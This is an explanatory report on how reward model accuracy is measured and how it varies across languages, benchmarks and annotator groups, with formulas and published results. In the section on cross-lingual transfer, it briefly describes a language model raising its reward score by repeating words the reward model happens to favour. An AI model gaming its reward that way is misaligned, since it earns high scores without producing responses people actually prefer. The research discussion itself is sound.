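# Reward model accuracy across languages, domains and annotator groups

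## How reward model accuracy is computed, and how an average combines groups

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response from an AI system. Developers train it on human choices so that it scores higher the responses people prefer, then use its scores where asking people again would be too slow or expensive. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training algorithm adjusts a language model towards responses that score highly. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the top score. Developers also filter training data by score. In all three uses, a wrong score favours the worse response.

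Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers hold some pairs back from training and count how often the model scores the chosen response higher. That share is the pair accuracy, and people usually compare reward models by this number alone. Its meaning depends on the language of the pairs, the kind of task and who labelled them.

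### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person chooses $y_1$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of three about 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average over all training pairs of

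$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the chosen response and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. A pair whose chosen response scores two points higher adds 0.13 to the sum, and a pair with the same gap the wrong way round adds 2.13, so training works hardest on its confident mistakes.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every response's score for a given prompt doesn't change the probabilities or the loss. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

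*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that the formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, and that annotators have no effects of their own, and that these assumptions often fail in practice. The last assumption matters most here. The score depends only on the prompt and the response, so it is the same for every annotator. If 70 of 100 annotators choose the same response, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two responses' scores is about 0.85, which gives a predicted probability of 70%. The model then predicts the group's split exactly but still matches only 70 of the 100 choices.

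### Three kinds of reward model

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, sort reward models into classifier, implicit and generative ones.

A classifier reward model is a language model with an added output layer. The language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and the layer multiplies these by learned weights and returns one score.

An implicit reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. Its score is

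$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model assigns to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a reference model, normally the same model before this training, and $\beta$ a fixed constant. A response scores well if training has made it more probable. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out that classifier and implicit models can share the same data, loss and starting model and differ only in how they compute the score.

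A generative reward model, or LLM judge, is a language model that judges responses in words, with or without special training. Researchers can ask it to grade each response separately or to pick the best of several. Malik and colleagues tried both methods with every generative model and reported whichever worked better, so a published accuracy for an LLM judge depends partly on the prompt.

### Pair accuracy and ties

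For $n$ held-out pairs, Razin and colleagues define accuracy as

$$\text{acc}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^{+}) > r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^{+}) = r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big]\Big).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A correct ordering counts as one point and a tie as half a point, so flipping a coin gives 50% accuracy, as does giving every response the same score.

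Not everyone gives half a point for a tie, and this choice can change a model's accuracy a lot. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models for generated video and counted ties as errors. VisionReward tied on 21% of pairs and averaged 58.0% accuracy. Half credit would raise that to about 68.5%, and leaving out the tied pairs would raise it to about 73%, level with VideoReward, the best reward model in the test at 73.3%.

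LLM judges produce ties in another way, because their choice can depend on which response comes first. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 each pair in both orders and counted contradictory answers as a tie worth half a point. GPT-6.1 picked the same response both times on 94.6% of pairs, so roughly 2.7 of its 72.0 points come from these ties.

Annotators may also judge two responses equal, but many datasets give them no way to record a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that annotators who see no difference pick at random, and argues that a reward model trained on such labels misjudges how strongly people prefer one response to another. Liu, Fan and Fu avoided the problem by dropping pairs with equal human ratings.

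Some benchmarks use more than two responses per item. Malik and colleagues mostly set one correct response against three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that won 90% of single comparisons would pass about 73% of such items if its errors were independent, so the two kinds of percentage should not be listed in the same column.

### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose the test pairs fall into groups: languages, tasks, or sets of annotators. If group $g$ holds a share $w_g$ of the pairs and the model reaches accuracy $A_g$ on it, then overall accuracy is

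$$A = \sum_g w_g A_g.$$

A test set might have 80% English pairs and 20% pairs in other languages. The first model gets 90% of the English pairs right and 70% of the others. A revised model does better in English and much worse in the other languages.

| | English (80% of pairs) | Other languages (20%) | Weighted by pairs | Both groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 70% | 86% | 80% |
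| Revised model | 92% | 62% | 86% | 77% |

The two-point gain in English raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points ($0.8 \times 2$), and the eight-point loss elsewhere lowers it by the same amount ($0.2 \times 8$). Overall accuracy therefore stays at 86%, and neither change can be detected from that figure alone.

Counting the groups equally exposes the fall in this case but would miss others. If English dropped to 85% and the other languages rose to 75%, the equal-weight average would stay at 80% while the pair-weighted average fell to 83%. The pair-weighted average is the chance of a correct answer on a random test pair, and the equal-weight average is the accuracy of a typical group. Either average reflects the accuracy users would get only if its weights match the mix of requests users make.

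The accuracy for "other languages" is itself an average. If the group contains ten languages, each with 2% of all pairs, accuracy on one of them could fall from 70% to 20% and overall accuracy would drop by only one percentage point.

Benchmarks weight their parts differently, and some use more than one weighting within a single score. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, an English test set that many later ones build on. Within most of its sections, every prompt counts equally, but the reasoning section gives mathematics extra weight to balance it against code, and a section of older test sets has half weight in the final score. RewardBench 2 takes an unweighted average over six domains, which range from 102 to 495 prompts.

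Weighting domains by their number of prompts instead of equally can reverse a ranking. On RewardBench 2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5 and the much smaller Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 78.4 when domains count equally. Weighting the same published domain scores by number of prompts gives Gemini 80.4 and Skywork 84.4. Skywork moves ahead because it beats Gemini on the three largest domains, which test for off-topic answers, factual errors and safety. Gemini leads on the three smallest, including mathematics, which has 183 prompts.

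Models with similar averages can also differ widely in accuracy on particular groups. In the video test by Li and colleagues, PickScore averages 69.7% and UnifiedReward-Flex-9B averages 68.4%, but PickScore is 14 points more accurate on one type of altered motion and 9.4 points less accurate on videos with reduced visual quality.

The problem is worse for groups of people, since the smallest groups supply the fewest comparisons. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) compared the two weightings across annotators' education levels in two preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. They measured how much more probable a DPO-trained model made the preferred response, which is related to accuracy but not the same. Education groups with few annotators tended to score below both averages, and weighting by comparisons gave their low scores little influence.

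### How precise a subgroup figure is

When an average is split into groups, each group's accuracy is estimated from fewer pairs, which usually makes it less precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test items as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent pairs without ties, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $p$.

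The chat subset of M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, has 296 pairs per language. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 296} = 0.023$, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.6 points either way, from 75.4% to 84.6%. Halving the width of this interval would take four times as many pairs. On a subset of this size, a three-point difference between two languages is on its own only weak evidence that the reward model is more accurate in one than the other.

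Translating existing pairs does not supply the missing ones. M-RewardBench has 66,787 instances, but nearly all of them are 2,869 items repeated in 23 languages. An item that is hard in French is probably hard in Italian, so the copies are not independent evidence about the average. Miller treats such copies as a cluster. MGSM, for example, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 school mathematics problems in several languages. Its correct standard error was 1.62 points, but treating all the questions as independent would have given 0.86.

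The same dependence helps when comparing two results. If two reward models score the same pairs, or one model scores the same pairs in two languages, much of the chance variation comes from the difficulty of the items and affects both results alike. Subtracting the results item by item removes this shared variation. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that on a coding test with 164 questions and models scoring near 50%, an ordinary comparison needs a gap of about 11 points for significance, while a typical paired comparison needs about 8.

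For right-or-wrong results the usual paired test is McNemar's. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that the model gets right only in English and $c$ the number it gets right only in translation. With a small correction for whole-number counts, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Pairs with the same result in both languages drop out, since, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they carry no information about a difference.

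In an invented example, a model gets 246 of 300 pairs right in English (82%) and 231 right in translation (77%). An unpaired comparison gives the five-point gap a margin of about 6.4 points either way, so the gap could be due to chance. A paired comparison also uses the number of pairs the model gets right in only one language. If 21 pairs are right only in English and 6 only in translation, McNemar's statistic with continuity correction is $14^2/27 = 7.3$, and the gap is clearly significant. If the counts are 57 and 42, roughly what unrelated errors would produce, the statistic is $14^2/99 = 2.0$, and the gap is not significant. Both cases have the same two accuracies, so readers can't run this test from published percentages alone.

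*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies a paired test to the Bradley–Terry probability of the chosen response before and after a change to the text. The test can detect when a model still picks the right response but by a smaller margin.

Annotator groups often can't be compared on the same pairs, because different people usually label different pairs. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 75% then requires about 1,100 pairs per group, according to the standard formula for two separate samples, which the software library *evalci* (2026) implements. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 20 languages with no real gap are tested at the 5% level, on average one will look significant, and *evalci* adjusts for this.

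### Changed wording and changed labels

A difference in accuracy between two groups can come from the text or from the labels.

A parallel benchmark is a test set with the same preference pairs in every language or dialect. It assumes that the right answer should stay the same when the wording is translated. For example, if a response contains the correct sum in English, its Hindi translation should contain it too. A model that reverses its choice after translation has therefore made an error, unless the translation is faulty. To guard against faulty translations, Gureja and colleagues had people check their machine translations, and removed prompts that contained several errors or depended on concepts specific to English.

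The right answer for the same pair of responses can differ between annotators, but a reward model that sees only the text gives the same two scores regardless of who is choosing. On a conflicting pair, where most members of one annotator group choose one response and most of another group choose the other, the model must be wrong for one of the groups. Such disagreement limits the accuracy that any model can reach, and Lambert and colleagues cite ceilings of 60 to 70% on older preference test sets. An accuracy of 68% could therefore be a serious failure on translated arithmetic but close to the best possible result on disputed opinions.

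Both the text and the standard for a good response may change across domains, as they do between code and conversation. The standard varies even within the safety section of RewardBench, where the chosen response is a refusal if the request is dangerous and an answer if the request is harmless but contains alarming words.

Razin and colleagues found that a reward model that is robust to one kind of change is not necessarily robust to another. They trained classifier and implicit reward models on the same general preference data, then tested them on paraphrased or translated responses and, separately, on mathematics and code. The implicit models were less robust than the classifiers to paraphrasing and translation, but did as well or better on mathematics and code.

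In real datasets, the wording and the annotators often change together, as when people in another country write their own prompts in their own language and label the responses themselves. A lower accuracy could then come from either change. To separate the two, researchers need either the same pairs in both languages with the labels held fixed, or the same pairs with labels from both groups of annotators.

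## Measured accuracy in languages other than English

Gureja and colleagues made M-RewardBench by translating the English pairs of RewardBench with Google Translate, and published the final version in July 2025. It covers 23 languages, counting Chinese twice because it appears in two scripts. The languages include French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Korean and Arabic, but none from sub-Saharan Africa.

Filtering removed 116 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, including a request for words that rhyme with "moon", a request to correct English grammar, and programming tasks about Excel functions. The remaining pairs fall into four categories: Chat (ordinary requests), Chat-Hard (pairs that are harder to tell apart), Safety, and Reasoning (mathematics and code).

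Gureja and colleagues also added 800 pairs of translations between English and either German or Chinese, using human ratings to decide which translation in each pair is better. The easy half pairs the best of five translations with the worst, while the hard half pairs translations with closer ratings. GPT-4o picked the better English-to-German translation in 95% of easy pairs but only 61% of hard ones. Accuracy on translation did not closely follow accuracy on the four main categories. Eurus RM 7B, a small classifier, averages 67.3% on those categories but reached 80.0% on translation, slightly above the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The comparisons with English below exclude the translation pairs because they have no English-only counterpart.

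### The drop from English

The accuracy of generative reward models fell by an average of 3 points from the English RewardBench to the multilingual M-RewardBench, while that of classifier and implicit models fell by more than 8. The largest drop was 6 points among generative models and more than 13 among both classifier and implicit models. Models that did well in English mostly did well in the other languages too, with a correlation of 0.92. English results are therefore a fair guide to how models rank in other languages, but they overstate how accurate the models are in those languages.

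Gureja and colleagues also published the drop in each category for the ten best models. Seven are generative, and the other three (URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, BTRM Qwen 2 7B and Tülu 2 13B DPO) are classifier or implicit models. The table gives the published averages for all ten, followed by averages for each group, calculated from the individual results.

| Category | Pairs per language | All ten models | Seven generative models | Three other models |
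|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 296 | −6.2 | −1.7 | −17.1 |
| Chat-Hard | 407 | −5.6 | −6.1 | −4.8 |
| Safety | 736 | −6.0 | −4.4 | −8.9 |
| Reasoning | 1,430 | −2.3 | −1.6 | −3.4 |

(The paper's running text gives 5.96 as the drop on Chat-Hard, but in its table that is the figure for Safety.)

Most of the difference between the kinds of model comes from Chat, where URM and Tülu each lost more than 20 points and every generative model lost fewer than 3. On Chat-Hard, the generative models lost slightly more than the others, so they do not lose less on every kind of request. Three models are too few to show that this pattern holds for classifier and implicit models in general. The drop on Reasoning may be small because numbers and program code change little in translation.

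### Differences between languages

Gureja and colleagues report that accuracy, averaged over all models, ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. Averaging the columns of their full table, which covers 23 models, gives a spread of about the same size, but the lowest language is Persian, at 64.1%. In that table, Portuguese averages 70.5%, Arabic averages 66.1%, and Hebrew, Hindi and Greek fall between 64% and 65%.

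Some models' accuracy varies far more by language than these averages do. The classifier Tülu 2.5 13B gets 75.2% in Portuguese but 56.3% in Hindi, little better than guessing. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model overall, varies less, from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French.

Accuracy tended to be higher for languages with more available data, which the study classified on an existing scale that goes up to class 5. It averaged about 67.5% for Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan languages and about 62.5% for Afro-Asiatic and Turkic ones, and was higher for languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script than for the rest. Data availability, language family and script overlap, and the benchmark has too few languages to separate their effects. For example, Turkish is the only Turkic language in it.

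Results for a few languages suggest that the amount of data does not fully explain the differences in accuracy. Persian and Hindi belong to class 4, one level above Romanian and Ukrainian, yet they average between 64% and 65%, while Romanian and Ukrainian both average more than 68%. All four languages are Indo-European, but Romanian is written in Latin script and Ukrainian in Cyrillic, while Persian and Hindi use other scripts. Script itself could affect accuracy, or it could be correlated with another factor, such as how much text in each language these models were trained on.

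### Changed choices behind an unchanged average

A model can keep the same accuracy in translation and still change its choice on many individual pairs. Cohen's kappa measures this kind of consistency. If $p_o$ is the share of pairs with the same result in both languages, and $p_e$ is the share that chance alone would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 when the results always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often.

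Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right in English and 800 right in translation. If its errors in the two languages were unrelated, it would be right both times on 64% of pairs and wrong both times on 4%, so $p_e$ is 0.68. Accuracy is 80% in each row of this table:

| Wrong in both languages | Wrong in only one | Same result in both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 120 | 160 | 84% | 0.5 |
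| 40 | 320 | 68% | 0.0 |

McNemar's test would show no difference in any row, because the model gets as many pairs right only in translation as it gets right only in the original. Kappa falls as the model changes more of its choices, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the bottom row, the model reverses its choice on almost a third of the pairs. A system that used this model to select responses would often answer the same question differently depending on the language it was asked in.

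No model that Gureja and colleagues tested made all the same choices in other languages as it did in English, which would give a kappa of 1. The most accurate models were not always the most consistent. Gemma 2 9B averaged 76.6% on M-RewardBench and Llama 3 70B averaged 71.8%, but Llama's choices agreed better with its own choices in English. In Indonesian, which the study examined more closely, generative models showed weak or negative agreement on many items. Most of the disagreement was in Chat, where generative models lost less than 2 points on average. There was less disagreement in Reasoning and Safety, where answers are easier to verify.

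### How much of the gap comes from translation

A faulty translation can lower measured accuracy even if the reward model handles the language perfectly. Gureja and colleagues tested this by translating the benchmark with both Google Translate and NLLB 3.3B, an open model that produces lower-quality translations. Scores were 1 to 3 points higher on Google's version. The best score was 83.5% on Google's translations and 81.2% on NLLB's.

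Changing the translator can thus move scores by about as much as the average drop for generative models. Gureja and colleagues list as a limitation that it is unknown how much further scores would rise with human translations. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a later study of score shifts, wrongly describes every language in the benchmark as professionally human-translated.

Native speakers checked samples in three languages by choosing the better of two responses to a prompt, shown in random order. Their choices matched the benchmark's labels on 84.1% of pairs in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. After the team filtered and refined the data, agreement rose to 94.2%, 95.3% and 98.0%, respectively.

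The later figures are less reassuring than they look because part of the improvement came from settling disagreements, not from better translations. Most disagreements came from Safety pairs in which the native speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels to fit what the category is meant to test. They did no matching check in English, so it isn't clear how many of the disagreements were related to language. The other 20 versions had no such check either.

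In a smaller exercise, study authors who speak Indonesian or Spanish labelled 50 pairs each, and some of their preferences reversed the English label. In one published Indonesian example, the prompt is about what happens if someone deliberately takes many sleeping pills. One response is a refusal, and the other warns of serious complications and death. People could disagree about that pair in any language, so a reversed preference does not always mean the translation is bad.

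A short calculation shows how much such reversals could matter. Suppose a model has true accuracy $a$, and the correct label changes in translation on a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs without anyone updating it. If these pairs are no harder for the model than the others, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = a - \varepsilon(2a-1).$$

If about 4% of pairs had outdated labels, the measured accuracy of a model at 85% would drop by 3 points. That error rate is within the range of disagreement left after refinement, which was 5.8% in Hindi, 4.7% in Indonesian and 2.0% in Spanish. For a model at 80% to lose 8 points, about 13% of the labels would have to be wrong, which is well above that range.

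The formula also implies that outdated labels lower measured accuracy most for the most accurate models. In M-RewardBench, however, the generative models at the top of the ranking lost the least accuracy. Classifier and implicit models lost at least 5 points more than generative ones. Label errors cannot explain this gap, because all models were tested on the same translations. The classifier and implicit models were worse at judging the translated text. The generative models' average drop of 3 points is small enough that translation could account for all of it.

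### Tests that do not translate everything

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) argue in *MM-EVAL* against translating whole preference datasets, because translation can make text less fluent or invalidate a label. They also argue that a translated English benchmark omits problems that arise only in multilingual use, such as a response that slips into another language. Their own benchmark has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, drawn from several sources.

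| Subset | Languages | Pairs | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11 | 1,970 | Mathematics problems from MGSM, with solutions that a model wrote in the language of the question |
| Chat | 7 | 444 | Conversations that people wrote and ranked |
| Linguistics | 6 | 450 | Questions about rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order |
| Language hallucination | 7 | 1,203 | Prompts that GPT-4o translated and native speakers revised; the rejected response contains stray words from another language |
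| Safety | 10 | 914 | Harmful prompts and unsafe responses from Google Translate; refusals that GPT-4o-mini wrote directly |

The MGSM problems in MM-Eval are translated from English, but most of the responses are not translated, which is an advantage. However, its languages do not share the same pairs, so it cannot measure a drop in accuracy from English the way M-RewardBench does.

Total accuracy ranged from 51.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 76.2% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a small classifier. GPT-4 scored 74.6%. Skywork's lead over GPT-4 comes entirely from the Safety subset, where Skywork chose the refusal on 81.7% of pairs and GPT-4 did so on 42.6%. Averaged equally across the other four subsets, GPT-4 scores 82.6% and Skywork 74.8%, which is consistent with the result that generative models handle other languages better.

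The Safety result is hard to interpret because the rejected responses are machine translations and the chosen ones are not. Son and colleagues argue that the labels are still valid, since the chosen refusals are both safer and more fluent. But a model's score will depend partly on how it rates translated text.

LLM judges tend to favour translationese. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 items in each of 30 languages from Belebele, a reading comprehension dataset. For each item, a judge compared the human version with a machine version made by translating the text into another language and back. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, kept the cases where the judge's choice stayed the same, and counted how often it chose the machine version. GPT-4o showed little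 of this bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones.

Judges favoured the machine version more when its internal representation in a language model was closer to that of English text, and when its wording was easier to predict from an English translation. Both are correlations, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that they cannot trace the bias to particular training data. The comparison is also limited because the human versions in Belebele are themselves translations from English. The researchers also tested Aya, a set of open-ended instructions, and XL-Sum, a summarisation dataset, and a conventionally trained judge kept a marked bias in low-resource languages on these too.

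Both responses in each M-RewardBench pair are machine translations, so a bias toward translated text favours neither and the benchmark can't detect it. A judge that scores well on it could still prefer a stilted translated answer to a natural one, and this would be most likely in the languages with the least data. The bias might also explain some of the low Safety scores on MM-Eval, where favouring the translated response means favouring the unsafe one, but nobody has yet tested that explanation directly.

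Translated benchmarks may also be worse at predicting how useful a reward model is. Son and colleagues compared benchmark rankings with results in best-of-N sampling and found a significant positive correlation for MM-Eval, but not for English-only or machine-translated benchmarks.

### Scores of newer models

The models in the original M-RewardBench study date from 2024 or earlier. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on M-RewardBench, its English original and MM-Eval. The table gives some of their results in percent, with the gap calculated before rounding.

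| Model | Tested by | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | Gap | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Anugraha and colleagues | 80.6 | 77.2 | 3.4 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Anugraha and colleagues | 89.7 | 88.5 | 1.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Anugraha and colleagues | 90.3 | 89.1 | 1.3 | 85.0 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | Anugraha and colleagues | 89.6 | 89.0 | 0.6 | 76.3 |
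| mR3-Qwen3-14B | Anugraha and colleagues | 90.8 | 89.2 | 1.6 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 86.0 | 85.8 | 0.2 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 88.8 | 88.1 | 0.8 | 77.5 |
| DIBJudge-Qwen3-8B | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 91.0 | 91.4 | −0.4 | 87.5 |

For generative models, the accuracy gap between English and other languages has narrowed from about 3 points to between 0 and 2 for most of the models listed. The most direct comparison is between Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, two generations of the same size from the same developer, which Anugraha and colleagues tested in the same way. Accuracy rose in English but rose more in the other languages, reducing the gap from 3.4 points to 1.3. Neither model had special training as a multilingual judge, unlike mR3, Nemotron and DIBJudge.

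Comparisons between studies are less reliable. In the original M-RewardBench study, GPT-4o scored 81.1%, and its accuracy was about 4 points per category lower than in English. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured 85.8% for nominally the same model, with a gap of 0.2 points from English. Differences in prompts, scoring or model version must explain these discrepancies, and could also explain some of the apparent progress in other models.

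English scores may also be approaching a limit. Most of the newer models in the table score between 88% and 91% on RewardBench. If some of its labels are wrong or disputable, the best models have little room left to improve in English, and the gap with other languages will shrink as scores in those languages catch up. Models differ much more clearly on MM-Eval. GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-Multilingual-49B are level on M-RewardBench, but GPT-OSS leads by almost 9 points on MM-Eval.

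There is less evidence for classifiers. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports 88.2% accuracy on M-RewardBench for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a classifier whose preference training used only English. The best classifier in the original study, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, scored 76.2%. *CROCO* gives no matching English score, but it reports six western European languages separately. Skywork averages 90.7% on those six, which implies about 87.3% on the rest, a difference of 3.4 points. The same calculation gives a difference of 3.3 points for URM and about 10 for Tülu 2.5 13B. Skywork is therefore much more accurate than URM in both groups of languages, but the gap between the groups is no smaller.

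Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also tested the generative model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which averages 90.8% overall and scores less than 1 point higher on the six western European languages than on the others.

Reward models that score high on translated pairs can score lower on other multilingual tests. On IndoPref, a set of Indonesian preferences, the best model Anugraha and colleagues tested reached 74.1%, about 15 points below its score on M-RewardBench. IndoPref has different prompts and labels, so the difference could reflect harder pairs, disagreement among annotators, or the model's weakness in Indonesian.

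### African and South Asian languages

Hindi is the only South Asian language in M-RewardBench. MM-Eval adds Swahili, and *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) adds Yoruba and Urdu. *PRIMEAPE* uses 20 English instructions translated by hand into Yoruba, Urdu, Hindi, French, Spanish and Norwegian. Five language models wrote responses in each language. Annotators with native or near-native proficiency then compared the responses in pairs, with ties allowed, and judged relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality separately.

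Because many judgements were ties, the study reports macro-F1 as well as accuracy. For each label, F1 combines how often a judge is right when it gives that label and how often it gives the label when it should. Macro-F1 averages this over the three possible labels, so a judge cannot score well by always giving the most common one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among twelve LLM judges, with a macro-F1 of 49.4 and an accuracy of 68.8%. A baseline that always gave the most common label for each language and criterion had an accuracy of 66.0% but a macro-F1 of only 28.3.

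Agreement with the annotators did not follow the languages' resource levels. It was highest in Hindi, where the median judge had a macro-F1 of 56.2, compared with 35.4 to 44.5 in the other six languages, including English. Differences in how often annotators declared ties probably explain part of this. Annotators declared a tie on overall quality for 2.0% of pairs in Hindi and 33.5% in Urdu, and the judges predicted ties much less often than people did. A judge that seldom predicts ties will agree more with annotators who seldom declare them, regardless of how well it handles the language.

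The most extreme failure was on safety in Yoruba, where GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models matched the annotators only 6% of the time because they almost always picked one response as safer. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the simple baseline there. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that language alone cannot explain the differences between their subsets, which vary in size, and the English subset also differs in tasks and response models. One annotator labelled each pair before a second person reviewed it, so the data don't measure how often two Yoruba speakers would have agreed.

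For languages with still less data, reward models sometimes fail to separate good responses from bad ones. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) translated a request for instructions on hotwiring cars, with one safe and one unsafe response, into Hindi and Bodo, a low-resource language of India. They scored the responses with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the same classifier that did best on MM-Eval's Safety subset. It gave the safe response the higher score in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe response higher, at −2.45 compared with −3.64 for the safe one. Over a larger set of responses, the scores of safe and unsafe responses were clearly separated in English and Hindi but overlapped heavily in Bodo. Translation errors could explain some of the overlap, because machine translation also tends to be weakest for languages with little data.

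Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered without retraining the reward model. Ghosal and colleagues trained a separate search model to find examples of good and bad responses in related languages with more data, and placed these before the text to be scored. They report that this improved the accuracy of a Llama-3.1-8B reward model by 24% in Santali, another low-resource Indian language, compared with scoring without examples. In Bodo, a smaller reward model improved by 13%.

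## How training on English preferences carries over to other languages

Most preference data is in English, and collecting as much in every other language would be expensive, so developers often train a reward model on English preference data and apply it to other languages. This can work because the underlying language model has usually learned many languages from ordinary text before it learns to score responses.

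### Reusing a reward model in another language

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) first showed that a reward model trained in one language can improve a language model that writes in another. They trained reward models for summarisation on human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and reward models for dialogue on ranked conversations in English, Spanish and Russian. They then applied each reward model to responses in the other languages, using best-of-N sampling for both tasks and reinforcement learning for summarisation only.

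Human judges compared the new responses with those the same language model gave before this step. In the most successful combination of languages, they preferred the new responses more than 70% of the time.

A reward model trained on another language sometimes gave better results than one trained on the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest this happens because reward models learn accidental patterns from their training data. A Spanish reward model might give higher scores to responses containing certain Spanish words that happened to be common in good responses, and a language model writing in Spanish could raise its score just by using them. An English reward model may have similar biases towards English words, but a model writing in Spanish rarely produces those words.

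To test this, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model judged its own language and 63% when it judged another. The difference is in the expected direction but small, so it is weak support.

Wu and colleagues also translated the training data into the target language and trained a new reward model on it. On average across 30 language combinations, responses chosen with the original reward model won 58.8% of comparisons, and those chosen with the new one won 57.5%. English was most often the best language to transfer from. All six languages have a fair amount of text available, and Wu and colleagues caution that the pattern could differ for languages with less.

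### English pairs compared with their translations

In a more controlled experiment, described in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate classifier reward model on each of the five language versions, so that the models differed only in the language of their training pairs. They did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and repeated it with the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

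The test set is RewardBench, translated into the same four languages. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged with equal weight over the benchmark's four categories. "Own" means the reward model was trained on preference pairs in the test language.

| Test language | Llama 3B, own | Llama 3B, English | Qwen 3B, own | Qwen 3B, English | Qwen 7B, own | Qwen 7B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
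| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 70.7 |

English training had a clear advantage only in the smaller models. With the 3B models, it gave higher average accuracy in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. With the 7B model, the advantage shrank to about a point and reversed in Spanish. The Spanish-trained 7B model had the highest average across the four languages of the five, at 77.0%, compared with 76.0% for the English-trained one.

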